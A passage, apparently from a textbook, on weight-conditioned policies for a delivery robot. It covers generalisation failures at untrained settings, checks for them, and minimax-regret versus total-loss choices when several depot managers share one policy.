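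Such a policy may fail at settings that were rare or absent in training. The best behavior can change abruptly as the weights change, while a neural network tends to respond smoothly to its inputs. Suppose the robot should run when the weight on ice is below 0.3 and shuffle when it is above. A network trained at 0.2 and 0.4 might respond to 0.3 with motor commands halfway between the two gaits, and the robot might fall on every kind of ground. The grid-world agent of Nikulski and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. It chose a wrong action in about 1 of 16 cases when tested far beyond its four training combinations.

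The developer can find such failures without knowing the best possible policy. The developer can first measure the return profile at many settings, including ones between the trained values. Under the weights $w$, the behavior at setting $w$ should score at least as high as that at any other setting. If it doesn't, the developer can make the dial select the better behavior. A second check is to raise the importance of ice while keeping the importance of the other grounds fixed, in which case the return on ice should never fall.

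A manager with a dial may also judge its settings by recent conditions alone. In a dry month, the manager sees only the benefits of a faster setting and may turn the dial up just before the first frost. The display should therefore show the measured returns on all three kinds of ground at each setting. The developer also has to choose the robot's default setting. If the three sets of weights from the start of the section are all still possible, the setting closest to B is the safest default by minimax regret.

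### Several users, one robot

Now suppose the three sets of weights belong to three managers, each in charge of a depot. The developer is no longer uncertain, but the table of scores and regrets is the same. If each manager gets the policy that suits them best, none of them has any regret. If the firm can maintain only two policies, choosing A and B leaves the third manager with a regret of 3 points, while choosing A and C leaves the second manager with a regret of 6.5. If all three must share one policy, B leaves the first and third managers with a regret of 3 points each.

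The choice is harder when most users agree. Suppose nine managers weight the grounds by their frequencies and a tenth has weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Under policy A, the nine lose nothing and the tenth loses 21 points. Under policy B, each of the ten loses 3 points, for a total of 30. A developer who minimizes the total loss, or who averages the ten sets of weights, ships A, and one depot bears the entire loss. A developer who uses minimax regret ships B. Arithmetic alone can't settle whether sparing one manager a large loss justifies small losses for the other nine.

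Both totals also assume that a point matters equally to every manager. Making each manager's weights sum to 1 only removes differences in scale, so it doesn't guarantee this. If a point matters more than one and a half times as much to the tenth manager as to each of the others, B has the smaller total loss. The firm might have grounds to think so, for instance if the tenth depot handles twice as many parcels, but it can't learn this from the managers' choices between policies.

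Pooling opinions by the worst case can put one manager's preferences ahead of the others', even though the rule sounds cautious on behalf of the group. Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2022), in *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects*, suggest that a company could question all its senior managers and form the most conservative estimate of the group's preferences. With the original three managers, this means shipping C, the policy with the best guaranteed score. The manager who cares most about ice gets their favorite, the second loses 6.5 points and the first loses 18.75.
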